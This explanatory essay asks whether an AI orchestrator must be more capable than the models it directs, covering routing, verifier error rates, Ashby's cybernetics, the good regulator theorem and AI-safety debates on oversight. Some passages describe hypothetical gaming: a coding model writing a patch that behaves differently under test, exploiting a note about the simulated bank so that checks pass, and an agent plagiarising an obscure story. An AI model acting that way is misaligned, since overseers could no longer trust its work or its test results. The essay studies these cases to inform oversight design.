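# Whether a controller must be more capable than the AI components it directs and oversees

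## What a controller does and what it would mean to outperform

Many AI systems consist of several models and programs working together. One part, the controller (also called an orchestrator), takes in a request, assigns pieces of the work to the others, receives their results and decides what happens next. The parts it directs, called components, can be language models, agents (models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser) or ordinary programs. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists four things an orchestrator determines: how to combine the components' outputs, whether it may overrule them, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop.

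Putting the strongest model in charge seems natural, and many developers do it, in large part to save money. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a larger model delegating to smaller ones as a common pattern. When Claude Fable 5 planned the work for cheaper Sonnet 5 workers, the system reached 96 percent of Fable 5's own score on a web-research test at 46 percent of the cost, according to Anthropic figures in The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*.

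Other developers do the reverse. Sakana AI sells Fugu, which the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) presents as a controller for "a team of more powerful frontier agent workers". In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), Su, Diao and colleagues trained a small model to call on stronger ones. Other arrangements fall in between. In Anthropic's advisor strategy, a small model runs the task and consults a large one when it gets stuck. In *ODSA* (2026), the controller and its workers are the same model in different roles.

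### Repairing a payment fault

Suppose a payments company finds that some customers are paying twice for one purchase. Its software sends a charge to the bank, waits a few seconds and, if no reply comes, sends the charge again. Occasionally the bank has already processed the first charge and only its reply was lost. The company gives the complaint to a system in which a small controller directs a much stronger coding model.

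The controller first routes the job, which means choosing the component that will do it. Here it picks the coding model over a cheap general model or a database tool. Then it plans the steps: reproduce the double charge, find the code responsible, write a repair, and write a test that fails without the repair. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) ran a similar loop on real software faults. A manager model sent workers to explore the code, wrote a plan from their reports, reviewed the resulting patch, and either approved it or asked for changes.

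Before the coding model starts, the controller restricts it. The model gets a copy of the code and some invented card numbers, but no live accounts and no permission to release anything. Software outside the model enforces these limits, so they hold whatever the model tries. While the model works, the controller or a separate program monitors it by reading its commands, and can stop it if, say, it starts looking for customer records.

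The coding model returns a patch that attaches an identifier to every charge, so that the bank can recognise and ignore repeats. The controller runs the tests, a mechanical check that requires no understanding of the code because the result is simply "passed" or "failed". Judging what the tests don't cover is harder, such as whether the identifier also works for refunds and monthly subscriptions. The controller might have a second model look for flaws in the patch. If that model proposes a different repair, the controller has to combine the two or choose between them, and it may override the coding model by using the second repair instead. Finally, the controller releases the repair, sends it back for another attempt or passes it to a human engineer.

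Few controllers do all of this. The one in *ODSA* decides what the workers should do next and when to accept one of their solutions, but never attempts the problem itself. A separate verifier call receives only the problem and the proposed solution. The faster version of Fugu does even less, picking which model takes the next turn without writing any instructions.

### What "outperform" can mean

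The most familiar meaning is task capability, or how often a model solves the tasks when it works alone. If the coding model can repair 80 of 100 payment faults by itself and the controller can repair 30, the controller is weaker, and the capability gap is 50 percentage points.

Coordination skill is how well a model chooses, instructs and combines other models. Measuring it requires keeping the workers fixed and changing only the manager. *CLAWARENA-TEAM* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does this with managers that can read only text and open only some of the files, so they have to delegate anything involving images or sound. The benchmark multiplies the share of questions answered correctly by a management factor, which drops when, for instance, a manager gives a worker files that the worker never uses.

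Of twelve managers, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60.0 percent. Ten others scored between 43.9 and 53.8 percent, and the small GLM-4.7-Flash scored 15.3 percent. Gemma 4 31B scored 43.9 percent while directing workers that ran mostly on the same model. Task capability surely affects these scores somewhat, since the manager has to assemble the final answer itself. Managers also seem to need a minimum level of capability. *SciOrch* (2026) put a model with 8 billion parameters in charge of 16 commercial models after a version with 4 billion failed to produce any valid task breakdowns.

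Trustworthiness is a separate quality. A more trustworthy model leaves fewer hidden faults in its work, and people can verify that work more easily. Xiong and colleagues' data suggest that managers with similar scores can differ widely in conduct. With GPT-5.5 as manager, each worker made an average of 0.48 attempts to reach files outside its permission. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each made 5.78, twelve times as many, although the two managers' overall scores were only 4.6 points apart (51.0 and 46.4). The workers were identical, so the difference came from how the managers set them up and instructed them. This is a narrow measure, and some of the attempts were probably just wrong file paths.

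The payment company's controller could easily be behind the coding model on task capability but ahead on the other two. It can't write the repair, but it may have learned from training on thousands of such jobs which model handles database code well and how much to tell it. Its output is also short, consisting of a choice of component, a few instructions and a verdict, which an engineer can read in a log. The coding model's patch, by contrast, might have one bad line among 400.

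### Three claims to test

"The controller must be more capable" is several claims, and evidence about one may not bear on the others. In each claim, "capable" means task capability.

- The results claim: the controller must be more capable than its components for the system to work well.
- The detection claim: the controller must be more capable than its components to catch their faults.
- The sufficiency claim: if the controller is more capable than its components, it will catch their faults.

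Liu asserts the results claim for software repair, writing that directing "requires a genuine capability gap". But one good counterexample would be enough to refute a claim about what a controller must be, and there are several candidates. Sakana AI reports that Fugu-Ultra, the more thorough version of Fugu, scored 73.7 percent on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, where the best of the listed workers, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 69.2 alone. Sakana AI's product announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, describes the controller as a small language model. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) says that earlier trained controllers also got more out of a fixed set of strong workers than any one worker achieved, but that such controllers struggle to use workers they did not encounter in training. The results claim therefore looks too strong as a general rule, and it remains open which of the controller's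 jobs it holds for.

None of those scores measures how well a controller detects faults, because a controller can raise a system's score just by sending each fault to the model most likely to repair it, without reading any patches. Testing the detection claim requires counting the faults that a weaker controller catches and misses.

An example in *Coordinator pattern* (Abrams, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's developer platform, bears on the sufficiency claim. Fable 5 directed cheaper Sonnet 5 workers to look up entrance fees and reservation rules for the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States. The team verified all twenty facts against official pages, but the coordinator had written the list of parks from memory and wrongly put Kings Canyon tenth instead of Great Smoky Mountains. Fable 5 made the same error when it worked alone under instructions to audit its own answer.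 The error was the controller's and not a component's, so it doesn't refute the claim, but it does show that a strong controller can direct a careful check of the facts about each item on a list without checking the list itself.

### Counting what a check catches

Whatever judges whether a piece of work is correct is a verifier, be it a model, a person or a program. It can go wrong in two ways, by rejecting good work or by accepting bad work, and so it needs two numbers. The true acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts. The true rejection rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. (Statisticians know them as sensitivity and specificity.)

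Say the coding model produces 100 repairs, of which 80 are correct, and the controller judges them all:

| | Correct repairs | Wrong repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller accepts | 68 | 8 | 76 |
| Controller rejects | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The true acceptance rate is 85 percent (68 of 80 correct repairs), and the true rejection rate is 60 percent (12 of 20 incorrect repairs). Of the 76 repairs accepted, 68 are correct, or about 89 percent, compared with 80 percent without a check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses this improvement to measure what a verifier adds when the system keeps generating new answers until the verifier accepts one.

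Overall accuracy would not show any of this. The controller in the table judges 80 of 100 repairs correctly, accepting 68 correct ones and rejecting 12 incorrect ones. A controller that accepts every repair is also right 80 times in 100, but it catches no incorrect repairs. Its accuracy rises as the component improves, reaching 99 percent if 99 repairs in 100 are correct.

Blind rejection is also a problem. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs written by AI models. In one batch of 222, about a third rejected every answer, right or wrong, which made them useless despite a perfect true rejection rate. *Veritas* (2026), a system for generating such programs, had a milder form of the problem. On 33 command-line tasks, its verifiers rejected 97 percent of answers that did nothing but accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions.

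The two errors have different consequences. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that when a system retries until something passes, wrongly rejecting an answer reduces throughput but doesn't affect the correctness of the final output. For the payment company, that means another attempt and a slightly larger bill, whereas a wrongly accepted repair reaches customers. The true rejection rate therefore matters most for oversight, provided that the acceptance rate is high enough for anything to be released.

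Both rates depend on the model that writes the answers as well as on the verifier. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as verifiers with 15 as writers of answers. Stronger writers changed the true acceptance rate only slightly but greatly lowered the true rejection rate, because their wrong answers were more coherent and had fewer obvious errors. We would expect this pattern if the detection claim were at least partly true.

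*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers evidence for the opposite view. Three frontier models checked their own solutions to hard mathematics problems step by step, and agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than they had written correctly. *Hard2Verify* takes this as a sign that verifiers may not need to match the models they check. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a checker that approved every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the share of steps that were right. The result shows that the models did better than that, but not what share of the wrong steps they caught. The comparison also didn't test a weaker model checking a stronger one.

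### Honest mistakes and faults shaped to pass

In the earlier patch that gives each charge an identifier, the coding model might build the identifier from the customer, the amount and the date. If a customer then buys two identical train tickets on one day, the second charge looks like a repeat of the first, so the bank ignores it and the company loses the money. The tests pass because they never include two equal purchases on one day. This would be an honest mistake, since nothing in the patch is there to get past the tests, and a better test or an attentive reader would find it.

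Now suppose the patch detects when it is running in the test environment and blocks the second charge only there. Every test passes, but customers still pay twice. The patch fails in this way because of how it is checked, and more tests in the same environment won't expose the fault.

Such faults can appear even if the coding model isn't scheming. A controller that sends back the failed tests each time and asks for another attempt selects for whatever passes. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) describes how a generator that adapts to past verdicts can find the verifier's weak points, so that a verifier with a good record on isolated answers accepts more and more wrong ones as it is reused.

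A judge's record on ordinary errors can be very different from its record on inputs chosen to fool it, and this gap is what matters for controllers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifiers used in training, cites an experiment in which the "answer" was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase of the kind that precedes reasoning. Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, accepted such non-answers 80.6 percent of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o (14.6 percent) and o1 (6.0 percent) did much better, so the choice of judge matters a great deal, but the synthesis concludes that larger judges are not reliably safer. These models are all old by now.

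The choice of test set matters even for honest mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* warns that a verifier can catch random errors well and still miss the ones its own generator tends to make, and recommends measuring the verifier only on that generator's errors. For the payment company, this means testing the controller on wrong repairs that this coding model wrote. The 60 percent in the table would then be a fair estimate for the next honest mistake, but not for a patch that behaves differently under test.

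## Arguments that a controller must match what it controls

Long before language models existed, people who studied machines and organisms argued that a regulator must match what it regulates. The most precise version comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

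Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) treats regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance sets the row, the regulator responds to that row by selecting a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby measures each side by its variety, the number of distinct moves available to it.

Take a water bath that stray heat can warm by any whole number of degrees from 1 to 12. Its cooler can remove 0, 1 or 2 degrees, so 12 disturbances face 3 responses. The cooler can't hold the bath at one temperature, but it can hold it to four:

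| Stray heat (degrees) | Cooling chosen, in the same order | Final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 degree too warm |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 0, 1 or 2 | 4 degrees too warm |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 0, 1 or 2 | 7 degrees too warm |
| 10, 11 or 12 | 0, 1 or 2 | 10 degrees too warm |

No other choice of responses gives fewer than four final temperatures. At any one cooler setting, each of the 12 disturbances adds a different amount of heat and so produces a different final temperature. With three settings, at most three disturbances can therefore end at the same temperature, so the 12 disturbances must produce at least 12/3 = 4 final temperatures. For the same reason, if only one final temperature is acceptable, the cooler can reach it after at most 3 of the 12 disturbances.

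In general, with r disturbances and c responses, there are at least r/c distinct outcomes. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he summarizes as "variety can destroy variety". He usually writes it with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, the disturbances carry 3.58 bits of variety and the responses remove at most 1.58, so at least 2 bits (four outcomes) remain.

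The law assumes that every disturbance eventually occurs, that the regulator gives one definite response to each, and, most importantly, that two different disturbances never lead to the same outcome under the same response. Ashby also drops the last assumption and shows that if each outcome appears k times in a column, the minimum falls to r/(kc).

Suppose the bath's owner cares only which four-degree band the temperature ends in, and the cooler's settings are 0, 4 and 8 degrees. Now k is 4, and the minimum number of outcomes is 12/(4 × 3) = 1. The cooler does nothing after 1 to 4 degrees of heat, removes 4 after 5 to 8 degrees, and removes 8 after 9 to 12. The bath always ends in the lowest band, although there are still four times as many disturbances as responses.

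Passive protection helps too. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference article, subtracts a term for buffering, which absorbs part of a disturbance before the regulator has to act. Insulation buffers a water bath, and Ashby's own example is a tortoise's shell.

Ashby says the law of requisite variety does not depend on experiment. It concerns which arrangements of a table are possible, and he compares it to the "theorem" that four objects can form a square while three can't. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, criticizes the law on these grounds, calling it "a limited tautology" and warning that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good options. The two positions are fairly close, since a tautology still applies wherever its conditions hold. The main task is to find out whether they hold for a given controller.

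### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, and the title has long been used as a slogan. Applied to AI, it seems to require the controller to contain a model of its components, and a model of a very capable component sounds very capable itself.

Conant and Ashby proved only that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system. In their setup, the state and the response together determine the outcome, and a regulator is "good" if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to a particular state and sometimes another. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, always giving the right one of the two would make outcomes more predictable, so this regulator wasn't the best available. If they lead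 to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one without making outcomes less predictable, so it wasn't the simplest.

In the theorem, "model" means only that mapping from states to responses. A lookup table qualifies, and so does a program that restores last night's backup after every failure, if that is always the best response, even though the program holds no information about what failed.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) calls the title and summary of the original good regulator paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics, because people usually take a model to be something that reconstructs a system's state. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result "correct but trivial". In *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, Harwood (2024) considers the result worth knowing but notes the debate over whether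 the original paper shows what its title claims.

Wentworth also tried to repair the good regulator theorem. In the version he calls "Little Less Silly", which *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* sets out under that name, the regulator sees only a clue about the system's state and has to act on the probabilities that the clue implies. A stronger version adds what Wentworth calls an information bottleneck, meaning that the regulator must compress its observations before it learns which goal it will have to serve. If the possible goals are varied enough, the compressed record has to preserve the probabilities of the system's states, because any distinction it drops might matter for some goal. The record is then a model of the system in something like the ordinary sense.

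Research on artificial life offers a different repair of the good regulator theorem. Simple simulated creatures often perform tasks with no visible model inside them, but Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment. However, the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial.

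Wentworth's stronger version fits an AI controller much better than a thermostat, because an AI controller reads long reports, keeps a short summary and then receives requests that nobody foresaw. It probably does need a model of what each component is good at and how each tends to fail. But it can have that model without having the components' abilities. A publisher can know that one translator is unreliable on legal terms and another is slow, and assign books accordingly, without being able to translate them.

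### What the controller has to match

Ashby's law seems at first to imply that the payments company described earlier cannot control its coding model. The model can return an astronomical number of different 400-line patches, while the controller has only three responses: release the patch, send it back or pass it to an engineer.

Most of the differences between those patches don't matter to customers, though, who can't tell what the variables are called or which of two equivalent loops the model wrote. Sending a faulty patch back keeps any fault from reaching them. One response therefore gives the same outcome for a vast number of disturbances, a case that Ashby's basic law excludes. In the adjusted formula, k is enormous and the minimum number of outcomes drops to one.

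The controller still has to tell faulty patches from sound ones. Ashby also addresses this, showing that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a million bits of variety a day. The general gets news from ten signallers, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at two bits per letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, under 6 percent of the ten million needed for complete regulation. Making the general more brilliant wouldn't get him any more information, but adding signallers would.

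Under the law, what a controller can control is limited by the information it receives and the responses available to it. The law sets no direct requirement for intelligence, and needing enough responses doesn't imply needing to be smarter than the system being controlled.

However, this doesn't show that a weak controller is enough, because the law of requisite variety measures information and leaves out the work of extracting it. With best play, a chess position is won, drawn or lost. Identifying the right one of these three answers takes less than two bits of information, but it can take an immense amount of calculation. The answer to "Does this patch ever charge a customer twice?" is likewise a single bit. Where checking is much easier than doing, a weak controller may be able to get that bit, and elsewhere it may not. The law doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it neither establishes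 nor refutes the detection claim.

When a regulator's capacity is fixed, Ashby advises looking for constraints, meaning regularities that make the disturbances less varied than they first appear. In his example, draughts, sunshine and cold objects disturb a water bath 400 times in a year. There are 3 to the power of 400 possible sequences, a number with 191 digits, yet a machine with three rules, one for each kind of disturbance, handles them all. Similarly, a controller that runs the same test suite on each patch can use the same small rule however many patches arrive.

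A regulator that receives only "good" or "bad" as feedback can still steer a system by making it leave each bad state until it reaches a good one. In Ashby's example of a telephone exchange, a selector tries one line after another, detects only whether each is engaged, and stops at the first free one. Retry loops in AI systems have the same structure. The controller needs very little understanding, but it does need a reliable signal, because the loop will stop at a faulty patch if that patch passes the tests.

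The source of a constraint also matters. If the coding model made only three kinds of mistake in its last thousand repairs, three checks may be enough until a new version of the model makes a fourth kind. A limit enforced from outside, such as having no access to live accounts, doesn't depend on the component behaving as it has before.

Ashby also offers an argument that favours the weak controller, at least for getting results. He distinguishes the regulator, which counters disturbances, from a separate party that only chooses the target. If the regulator is perfect, whoever sets the target has complete control over the outcome without countering any disturbances. People control the temperature of a room this way when they set a thermostat. Similarly, the payments company's controller can ask for each purchase to be charged exactly once and leave the complications of the code to the coding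 model. This stops working when the coding model is itself a source of disturbances, because the controller then has to regulate the coding model.

### Many services or one general mind

Researchers in AI safety have argued over a version of this problem since 2019, when Eric Drexler published *Reframing Superintelligence*. Much of the earlier writing had imagined advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which many systems each perform a task and general intelligence belongs to the whole collection. One service develops new services, so the collection can come to cover any task without any single system covering them all. Drexler gives language translation as an example of a safe service that might become superhuman.

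On this view, there is little reason for the controller to be the most capable part. Drexler's later essay, *The Open Agency Model*, argues for "open agencies" in place of opaque, unitary agents. An open agency has separate roles for exploring possible plans, choosing between them, carrying them out and auditing the results, as a company does when it builds a factory. Drexler adds that the model describes the roles but not which systems fill them, so "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The same powerful AI system could fill several of the roles. The structure protects people by having one system propose and another criticise.

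Richard Ngo, who had discussed the ideas with Drexler, replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectual jobs before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as any human. But he thought that more powerful services would be harder to make safe, while weaker ones would be harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

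Ngo argues in part that many tasks don't divide cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Modules could learn their own ways of dividing it, but then people might not understand what any module was for. Ngo adds that if this still counts as a system of services, then so does a human brain, with each lobe as a service.

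Ngo's objection about the overseer applies most directly to controllers. Something has to combine the services so that they perform well on new tasks, and Ngo expects this to require a broad understanding of the world. The overseer would also have to carry out and monitor long, complex plans, so it couldn't easily be as narrow and short-sighted as the services beneath it. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the services to pursue them.

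Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer that the overseer can itself consist of bounded services. He thought the real disagreement would then be over whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one. He also reported that they agreed companies will be tempted to remove people from the loop and merge their narrow systems into one that pursues something like "maximise shareholder value". Drexler accepted that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

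The success of the small trained controllers described earlier is some evidence against Ngo's argument. But he was writing about new tasks. The controllers' trouble with workers that weren't used in their training is the sort of weakness his argument predicts, although new workers aren't quite the same as new tasks.

A harsher version of the objection comes from Nate Soares's 2022 post *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, where he answers an "Imaginary Eric" and warns that he has probably misunderstood some of the people he portrays. The same words appear in a forum thread as a reply from "Nate" to Drexler. Drexler's answer, collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, addresses "GTP-Nate", as though a language model had written the reply.

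Soares argues that splitting AI into services either loses "the heart of intelligence" and makes the services too weak to matter, or leaves one of them with enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend). Drexler replied that his proposal never assumed limited intelligence. His argument was that collusion among highly intelligent systems is fragile under conditions that are natural to implement.

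The thread was about a related design in David Dalrymple's (davidad's) *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). His architecture separates learning a model of the world from planning with that model, and both from acting in real time. He concedes to Soares that one part will contain "enough AGI", and places that part in the planning stage. A checking program would then have to prove that each plan meets a formal specification. Capable AI could speed up the checker but couldn't change its verdicts. One commenter worried about "playing shell games" with the source of large effects on the world, or moving the dangerous part around without making it safe.

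Soares is probably right that a system able to do very general work needs some very capable part. But his argument doesn't show that this part must be the controller. It could equally be the coding model, the planner or a critic. If so, the results claim doesn't follow from his argument, and the alignment problem becomes whether a less capable controller can tell when the capable part goes wrong.

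Soares makes a separate argument against a plan to train a second system to report what the first one knows. He compares the plan to scanning the brains of animals throughout their evolution. The scans might decode a mammal's vision quite well, then fail once a descendant began to reason about abstract mathematics. A reporting system that kept up would itself need to be very capable, and its developers would then need a way to trust it. This argument supports the detection claim more directly than the argument about services does, but it relies on capabilities jumping suddenly. It also applies only to overseers that read a component's thoughts, which a controller that just tests a finished patch does not need to do.

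### The informed oversight problem

Even a controller more capable than its components may not be able to judge their actions properly. In a 2016 essay, *The informed oversight problem*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described an overseer that is more intelligent than the agent it judges. The agent may still know something about an action that the overseer doesn't.

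His example is plagiarism. An agent asked for an original story can copy an obscure one instead. The agent has the source, but even an overseer that writes far better stories would have to search everything ever published to find it. If the overseer gives up and judges the story on its quality, it rewards the copying.

Something similar could happen at the payments company, even with a controller stronger than the coding model. While exploring the company's files, the coding model might find a note that the simulated bank used for testing discards repeated charges, and then write a patch that works only because of this. A controller that sees just the patch and the test results has little reason to check how the simulated bank treats repeats. Even if it could write a better repair, that ability wouldn't reveal what this one relies on.

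Cases like this count against the sufficiency claim. The stronger controller is like Ashby's general, who needs more signallers and wouldn't gain much from more talent. The obvious remedy is to let the overseer see what the component read and did while producing its answer, or see its internal state. Software outside the coding model can record every file the model opens, which would reveal the note about the simulated bank even if the model didn't mention it. If the model had instead learned during training how such simulated banks usually behave, the record wouldn't show that.

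## Choosing which component gets a task

The payments company's controller has to choose a component before it has any work to check. To route a job well, it needs to predict how likely each component is to succeed and how much it will cost, but it doesn't need to be able to do the job itself.

Suppose the company has two specialist models, one for database faults and one for faults in web pages, and that each kind makes up half of its jobs. Each specialist repairs 90 percent of the faults of its own kind and 40 percent of the others. Used alone, either one repairs 65 percent overall. A router that sends 95 percent of jobs to the right specialist does much better:

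0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 40 = 87.5 percent

In general, a router that sorts a share p of the jobs correctly has a success rate of 40 + 50p percent. It therefore beats either specialist alone if it sorts more than half the jobs correctly, and it reaches 80 percent if it sorts 80 percent correctly. The router can do this even if it can't repair any faults itself, because it only has to tell a database fault from a web-page fault, which is far easier.

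### When routing cannot help

Routing is no better than picking at random if the components don't differ. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) measures the possible gain by dividing a perfect router's score by the score of a router that picks at random. For the two specialists, this ratio is 90/65, or about 1.38. For two models that each repair 65 percent of both kinds of fault, it is exactly 1.

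A high ratio doesn't always call for a router, though. If one model repairs 90 percent of everything and the other 40 percent, the ratio is again 1.38, but the company can simply use the better model every time. A router is then useful only for saving money, by giving the cheaper model the jobs it can do. How the router weighs price against success matters a lot. Bhatt and colleagues divide a score for expected correctness by price. Under that rule, a model that succeeds 40 percent of the time at a tenth of the price would get every job and leave most payment faults unrepaired. They also warn that a weak but very cheap agent can cancel the benefit of routing.

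One experiment tested whether people delegate questions well. Participants answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and could hand any question to an AI model or another person, at a price. They got 58 percent right, compared with about 60 percent for people in a pilot study who could not delegate. When software suggested whom to use, participants got 61 percent. These differences are small for a study of 80 people, but the software had no mathematical ability and only kept count of who had been right on which kind of question.

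### Training a small model to route

Su and colleagues published their training method, ToolOrchestra, in November 2025. The resulting controller, Orchestrator, has 8 billion parameters. It works for up to 50 rounds, and in each one it reasons about what the task still needs, calls a tool and reads the result. Its tools include web search, a code interpreter, specialised mathematics and coding models, and general models such as GPT-5.

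Orchestrator is given a description of each model, so it doesn't have to discover what each one is good at. To produce the descriptions, Su and colleagues ran every model on ten sample tasks and had another language model write them from the results. The description of Qwen3-32B, for instance, lists strength in biology and trouble with exact chemical names.

During training, the controller attempts each task several times. An attempt that fails earns nothing, however cheap it was. An attempt that succeeds earns

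R = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + p₃m₃ + …

Each m measures one feature of the attempt, such as correctness, cost, running time or the number of calls to a particular tool. Each p, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives to that feature. The m values run from 0 to 1 within a batch of attempts, so the cheapest attempt scores 1 for cost and the most expensive scores 0. If the user gives cost a weight of 0.5, the cheapest attempt earns half a point more than the most expensive one, if they are otherwise identical. A user with confidential files can put weight on local search and none on web search.

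The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same task and makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. Su and colleagues also varied the available tools and their prices from task to task, so the controller couldn't rely on a single tool.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, Orchestrator scored 37.1 percent, compared with 35.1 percent for GPT-5 with search and code tools but no other models. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for phone companies, shops and airlines, Orchestrator scored 80.2 and GPT-5 scored 77.7. Orchestrator called GPT-5 in only about 40 percent of its steps on that benchmark.

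Most of Orchestrator's score comes from the models it calls. Before training, the same small model scored 4.7 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with basic tools and 30.6 percent once it could call stronger models. Training added another 6.5 points, but it had a larger effect on the average cost per question, which fell by two thirds, from 27.6 to 9.2 cents.

Controllers that haven't been trained for the role can rely heavily on one or two models. In a pilot study on 300 questions, Qwen3-8B, the model from which Su and colleagues built Orchestrator, passed the task to GPT-5 in 73 percent of cases. When GPT-5 was the controller, it called itself or the cheaper GPT-5-mini in 98 percent. In the main tests, it called GPT-5-mini about twice as often as GPT-5 and scored only 21.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, far below its own score without any models to direct and also below the score of the untrained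 Qwen3-8B.

Su and colleagues treat both habits as biases, but in the pilot they had told the controllers to get the best results at the lowest cost, so GPT-5 may have relied on GPT-5-mini partly to save money. Qwen3-8B's habit of deferring to a strong model was expensive, but sensible for a weak model that can't tell which questions are easy. A weak controller that defers to a strong component at least gets that component's work, while a strong controller that delegates to a weak component can do worse than if it had worked alone.

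### Three other small controllers

Researchers have also varied how much a small controller decides. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to write a whole plan at the start. *Trinity* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller controller that picks only the next model and its role. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) presents a controller that plans in stages.

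| System | Parameters | What the controller decides | What it learns from | One result, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolOrchestra | 8 billion | The next tool or model to call | Success, cost and user preference | Humanity's Last Exam: 37.1 (GPT-5: 35.1) |
| Conductor | 7 billion | Up to five steps, with a worker and an instruction for each | Success, plus partial credit for a readable plan | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science: 87.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro: 84.8) |
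| Trinity | 0.6 billion | The next model and its role | Success only | LiveCodeBench, programming problems: 86.2 (GPT-5: 83.8) |
| E3-ORCH | 7 billion | One milestone at a time, its subtasks and who does each | Success, cost and whether plans can run | GAIA, research questions: 45.7 (GPT-5-mini: 30.6) |

The workers are old models by now, so the scores are useful only as comparisons.

Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor, a model that assigns tasks to seven worker models, on 960 problems. It received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer from a well-formed plan, and 0 for an unreadable plan. Across seven benchmarks, the Conductor averaged 77.3 percent, while GPT-5, the best of its workers, averaged 74.8 percent.

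Some of that gain comes from choosing workers and some from instructing them. A test in which every worker was GPT-5 helps separate the two effects. On three benchmarks, GPT-5 averaged 68.6 percent alone, 69.8 when the Conductor directed copies of it, and 72.9 when the Conductor could choose among different models. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore depended on having different models to choose from. A router has nothing to do when its components are identical, but the Conductor can still add the small remainder because it also splits up tasks and has workers build on each other's answers.

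In the second test, a controller with 3 billion parameters learned to pick the same workers in the same proportions as the larger version, but it wrote poorer instructions and scored lower. Choosing a component seems to take less capability than telling it what to do.

Nielsen and colleagues also put GPT-5 in the Conductor's place. With all seven workers available, GPT-5 averaged 60.0 percent on four benchmarks, partly because it gave the final check to weak models, which spoiled the answer's format. Limited to the three strongest workers, it averaged 70.0 percent, compared with 75.6 percent for the Conductor. Most of that gap came from a single coding benchmark, but the result agrees with Su and colleagues' finding that a model can be excellent at the tasks and still misjudge which other models are good at them.

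Trinity's controller "need not be as capable as the underlying agents", according to Xu and colleagues. Its small language model reads the conversation so far, and the system discards any text that the model writes. An add-on with about 10,000 parameters turns the model's internal state into ten scores, one for each of the seven available models and three roles. A "thinker" plans, a "worker" does the task, and a "verifier" either accepts the answer or asks for a revision. The verifier is one of the large models, so the controller never judges an answer itself. The run ends when a verifier accepts an answer or the turns run out.

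The controller was trained with an evolution strategy, which makes about 32 slightly altered copies of it, tests each on some tasks, and blends the best into the next version. A standard reinforcement-learning method did much worse, scoring 25 percent on LiveCodeBench under tight output limits, compared with 61 percent for the evolution strategy. Each parameter affects a run's success so little that the standard method could hardly find which way to adjust the parameters.

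The small size of Trinity's controller is less surprising given how easy its sorting task was. Xu and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier, reading the small model's internal state, could tell without error which of four benchmarks a question came from. The controller resembles the router in the worked example, except that it can sort perfectly. Real requests don't come from four distinct benchmarks, so Trinity's scores probably overstate how well it would handle them.

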